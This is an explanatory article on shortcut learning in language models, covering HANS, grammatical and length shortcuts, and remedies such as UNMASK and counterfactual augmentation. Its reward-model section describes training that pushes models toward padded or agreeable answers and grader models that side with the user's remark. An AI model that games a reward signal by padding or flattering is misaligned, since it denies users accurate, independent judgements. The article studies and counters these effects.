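Texts can contain coincidences like the one in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level. In *natural language inference*, for years a standard test of language understanding, a model must decide whether one sentence implies another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models often passed this test with a shortcut, answering "yes" whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. The shortcut gives the right answer for only some pairs of sentences.

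| First sentence | Second sentence | Implied? |
|---|---|---|
| Angry tourists helped the lawyer. | Tourists helped the lawyer. | yes |
| The judge called the lawyer. | The lawyer called the judge. | no |

Many models learned the task from MNLI, which has 392,702 sentence pairs for training. Among the pairs with complete word overlap, 2,158 support the shortcut and 261 contradict it, so the shortcut is right 89% of the time. About half of the exceptions have a word like "not" in the first sentence only. A model could keep the shortcut and handle those exceptions with a second one about negation.

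McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate HANS, a test of 30,000 new sentence pairs with complete word overlap. In half of them, the first sentence implies the second. The language model BERT, trained on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. Its scores on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, were as follows.

| The second sentence consists of | Accuracy when implied | Accuracy when not implied |
|---|---|---|
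| words from the first, rearranged | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken run of words from the first | 99% | 4% |
| a complete clause of the first | 98% | 16% |

BERT misjudged every pair that swapped subject and object, although earlier tests suggested it could tell the two apart. McCoy and colleagues therefore mainly blame the training data. When they added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT got almost all of HANS right and did no worse on MNLI.

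The improvement did not always extend to kinds of sentence missing from the added pairs. In one experiment, the added pairs included passive sentences that did not imply the second sentence, but none that did. BERT's score on passives that did imply it then fell from 100% to 0%, apparently because BERT had replaced one shortcut with another.

Later models do better. In *UNMASK*'s tests, BERT scored 52.4% on HANS overall, and RoBERTa, a similar network with more pretraining, scored 74.5%. Even if RoBERTa got every implied pair right, it must have got at least 49% of the pairs that weren't implied right. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models that had learned only to predict text. These did poorly on HANS when given just the question, but much better after a single worked example. The unfamiliar format may therefore have caused part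 of the initial failure.

### Grammar as a clue to the subject

A sentence's grammatical form can also act as a shortcut. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, give the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The second question is nonsense, but it has the same parts of speech in the same order as the first.

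To study this under controlled conditions, the researchers trained three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on 21,606 examples of facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a place belongs to. Each kind of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. They then varied the wording, using either the usual pattern for that kind of fact or one from another kind. The largest model's accuracy was as follows.

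| Wording | Usual pattern | Borrowed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Words of opposite meaning | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

With the usual pattern, reversing the meaning made no difference, so the model made little use of what the sentence said about the two things. But it rarely gave the expected answer to nonsense, so the Paris example isn't typical.

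The design may also exaggerate the problem. The training sentences were written to state only that two things were related, so that the words would not reveal the kind of fact. The pattern may then have been the only clue to whether the answer should be, say, a country or a continent, in which case a model would be right to use it.

To test models already in use, Shaib and colleagues took instructions from a public training collection and sorted them by whether the model answered correctly with the original wording. They then replaced words in the instructions with synonyms. When the task was to judge the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o was right 69% of the time with instructions that had worked in their original wording and 36% with the others. OLMo 2 was right 85% and 48% of the time, respectively.

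These gaps are weak evidence of a grammatical shortcut, because an instruction that failed once, for whatever reason, is likely to fail again when its words are replaced with synonyms. Shaib and colleagues also call their results for GPT-4o speculative, because they could not confirm that the model had been trained on this collection.

### Length and agreement in reward models

Length is an even easier feature to detect. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a model to recognise fake news in Urdu on a collection where fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. In a second collection, both kinds averaged 160 to 170 words and half of the articles were real, but the model classified 99.7% of them as fake. The collections also differed in subject matter, but length is the most likely explanation.

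Length can have a wider effect when it influences a *reward model*, a model that scores answers and is used to train language models. To build one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model gives each answer a score *r* and learns scores that make the human choices as probable as possible:

```
P(people choose A over B)  =  1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))
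```

Suppose people choose the longer answer 70% of the time. Longer answers may contain more information, or they may just look more thorough. Either way, a reward model that uses only length will learn to score the longer answer ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 points higher.

The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a setting β determines its strength. If training finds the best solution, then

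```
new probability of an answer  ∝  original probability × exp(r / β)
```

The table shows what happens if the original model produces two kinds of answer equally often. One column covers long and short answers, and the other covers answers that agree or disagree with the user, assuming that people choose the agreeable one 60% of the time.

| β | Share of long answers | Share of agreeable answers |
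|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 98% |

With β = 1, the language model reproduces the human preferences. With a smaller β, it turns a moderate preference into something it does almost every time. Training can also make length a less useful sign of an informative answer, because a language model can add words without adding information.

### Training on pairs that differ in one respect

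One remedy is to add pairs of answers that differ in only one respect. The reward model learns to prefer the correct answer when the difference should matter (for example, one answer contains a factual error) and to score both equally when it should not (for example, one answer has padding).

To see why this can work, suppose that the longer answer in every human comparison also contains more information, just as clouds appeared with every tank. If the reward model adds *a* points for information and *b* for length, the comparisons determine only the sum, *a* + *b* = 0.85. Adding pairs that differ only in padding makes *b* = 0 the best choice, so *a* = 0.85.

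Adding ties works less well if people prefer longer answers even when the information is the same, because the ties then conflict with the human comparisons. If people choose the longer answer in 70% of 1,000 comparisons, adding 1,000 ties lowers that preference only to 60%. With β = 0.2, the language model would still give the longer answer 88% of the time.

In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) tested a related remedy on six models that graded solutions to maths problems. To each problem they added a remark from the user, who called the solution correct, called it incorrect, or was unsure. In one set of training data, the remark predicted the right grade 95% of the time, but this relationship was reversed in the test data.

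The models trained on these data had an average AUC of 0.06 to 0.08 in the test, where guessing gives 0.5. Models trained on data in which the remark predicted nothing reached 0.69 to 0.79. Without this extra training, the models scored 0.11, so they already tended to side with the user. A user's opinion can be evidence about a solution, but someone who asks for a grade presumably wants an independent judgement.

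### Proposing shortcuts and testing them

These remedies require someone to know the shortcut. *UNMASK* automates the search for shortcuts in models that classify text:

1. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text, for example according to whether the second sentence contains "never".
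2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. The method checks whether the classifier gives that label too often to texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label.
4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and another language model checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the label falls, the method concludes that the classifier relied on the pattern.

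The last step does with text what swapping the background does with a photograph. On MNLI, the search found ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. Judging by the edits, BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it was strongly associated with contradiction in the data. A correlation in the training data is therefore not enough to show that a model uses it.

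The method can also use the confirmed patterns as group labels. When the task was detecting toxic comments, retraining BERT's last layer with these groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand. Retraining the last layer did not work well on the sentence pairs, but a different correction, which discounts what a simple model can predict from the patterns alone, raised BERT's score on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%.

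The main weakness is that the search finds only patterns a short program can express, which excludes many shortcuts involving topic or style. The edits may also change more than the pattern they target. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the right answer. When several patterns occurred together, the method usually removed them all at once, so it may overstate the effect of each one.

The first two steps also revealed clues in a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. In the part about safety, apologetic refusals were always the preferred answers. In the part about factual accuracy, headings helped to predict which answer was preferred. In another part, long or heavily formatted answers were mostly the rejected ones, so a reward model that generally preferred long answers would do badly there. This search examined only the data, so it doesn't show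 whether any reward model uses these clues.

### Averaging over rewritten inputs

Someone who cannot retrain a model can still change its input. The method that Matton and colleagues propose, *counterfactual test-time augmentation*, rewrites the input once for each possible value of the shortcut and averages the model's predictions:

```
prediction  =  Σ w_s · (model's probability for the input rewritten with value s)
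```

The weights *w_s* add up to 1. Suppose a maths solution, judged by itself, has a 70% chance of being correct, and there are only two possible remarks, "correct" and "incorrect", which were right 95% of the time in training. The remark "correct" then multiplies the odds by 19 and "incorrect" divides them by 19, as the background did for the cows. The model gives the solution a 97.8% probability of being correct with the remark "correct" and 10.9% with "incorrect".

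With equal weights, the average is 54.4%, whatever the user said. This is too close to 50%, but Matton and colleagues prove that fixed weights still rank solutions as well as possible without the shortcut, if the remark and the solution are independent given the right grade. Weighting each remark by its frequency in training among solutions with the same content recovers the correct probability. The weight for "correct" is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, so the weighted average is 0.68 × 97.8% + 0.32 × 10.9% = 70%.

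These frequencies can't be measured directly, so the method estimates them from the probability the language model assigns to each rewritten text. If checks suggest the estimates are unreliable, it uses equal weights. The table shows average AUC on test data in which the shortcut had reversed. The second task was to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the shortcut.

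| Task and training | Original input | Averaged predictions | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, trained on the whole text | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths, trained on the grade only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Occupation, trained on the whole text | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, trained on the label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Maths, no extra training | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
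| Occupation, no extra training | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

The main weakness of the averaging method is that someone must know the shortcut and all its possible values, and be able to change it without changing anything else. This is easy for a remark at the end of a text but harder for the text's tone. Averaging also can't teach a model a skill it lacks. After it removed the remark's influence, the models without extra training could still barely tell good solutions from bad ones.

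Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, describe a correction that doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital notes showed each of 16 diseases. Changing one word for the patient's gender altered the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease.

Their method compares the answers the model favours at an early layer and at the last one. It reinforces a preference that grows between the two layers, opposes some that do not, and leaves the answer alone if the layers disagree. This corrected 17.7% of the errors and made 1.3% of the correct answers wrong. For high blood pressure, the disease most affected by the gender word, the share of answers that changed fell from 53.5% to 38.0%, so much of the shortcut remained.

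### What broad pretraining changes

Broad pretraining can reduce a model's reliance on one shortcut but not another. RoBERTa did much better than BERT on HANS, but its worst-group accuracy in detecting toxic comments was 55.7%, compared with BERT's 59.0%. The groups depend on which demographic identity a comment mentions.

A model may also know the core feature and still use a shortcut. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on pairs of sentences with all the nouns removed. To compare models, they calculated how much of each one's advantage over guessing remained:

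```
share retained  =  (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)
```

On MNLI, the models retained 36% to 70%, although the sentences had lost much of what a person would need to answer. The models might have memorised MNLI, which is old and widely copied, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected new pairs, based mostly on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some pairs imitated MNLI's style, including its clues, such as "not" or "never" in a second sentence that contradicts the first. Others avoided the best-known clues.

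| New pairs | Normal accuracy | Share retained without nouns | Share retained with only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In MNLI's style | 98–100% | 50–75% | 42–59% |
| Without the clues | 93–98% | 37–57% | 62–74% |

When the nouns were removed, all eight models retained more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the pairs without clues. Seven models were also tested with only the nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not", and these retained more on the pairs without clues. Memorisation can't explain this, because the pairs were new. However, the pairs without clues were longer, and most had been checked by only one person.

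The models were almost as accurate on complete sentences without the clues, so they could evidently do the task properly. Removing the nouns forces a model to guess, so it is reasonable for it to use whatever clues remain. The experiment shows that the models can use the clues, but not that the clues often override the meaning of a complete sentence.

The same objection applies to some of the evidence in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026), which studied CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Removing the description of what influences what, which a formal answer usually needs, lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even without the probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models did 11 to 21 points better than guessing.

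CLadder's questions contain strong patterns. A model can answer many questions about the effect of a treatment just by comparing the first two probabilities. A random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, scored 87% using only surface features of the text. Clarke and colleagues think the language models probably learned such patterns from published CLadder questions.

Two of their other results are harder to explain as reasonable guessing, because the questions still contained everything needed to answer them. On CounterBench, a similar test from other researchers, the leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the same as guessing. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1% there, so CounterBench seems to have surface patterns too, but the language models were not using the ones the random forest used. GPT-5.2 also answered one CLadder question correctly every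 time, but got it wrong almost every time after "hard" was removed from "hard-working".
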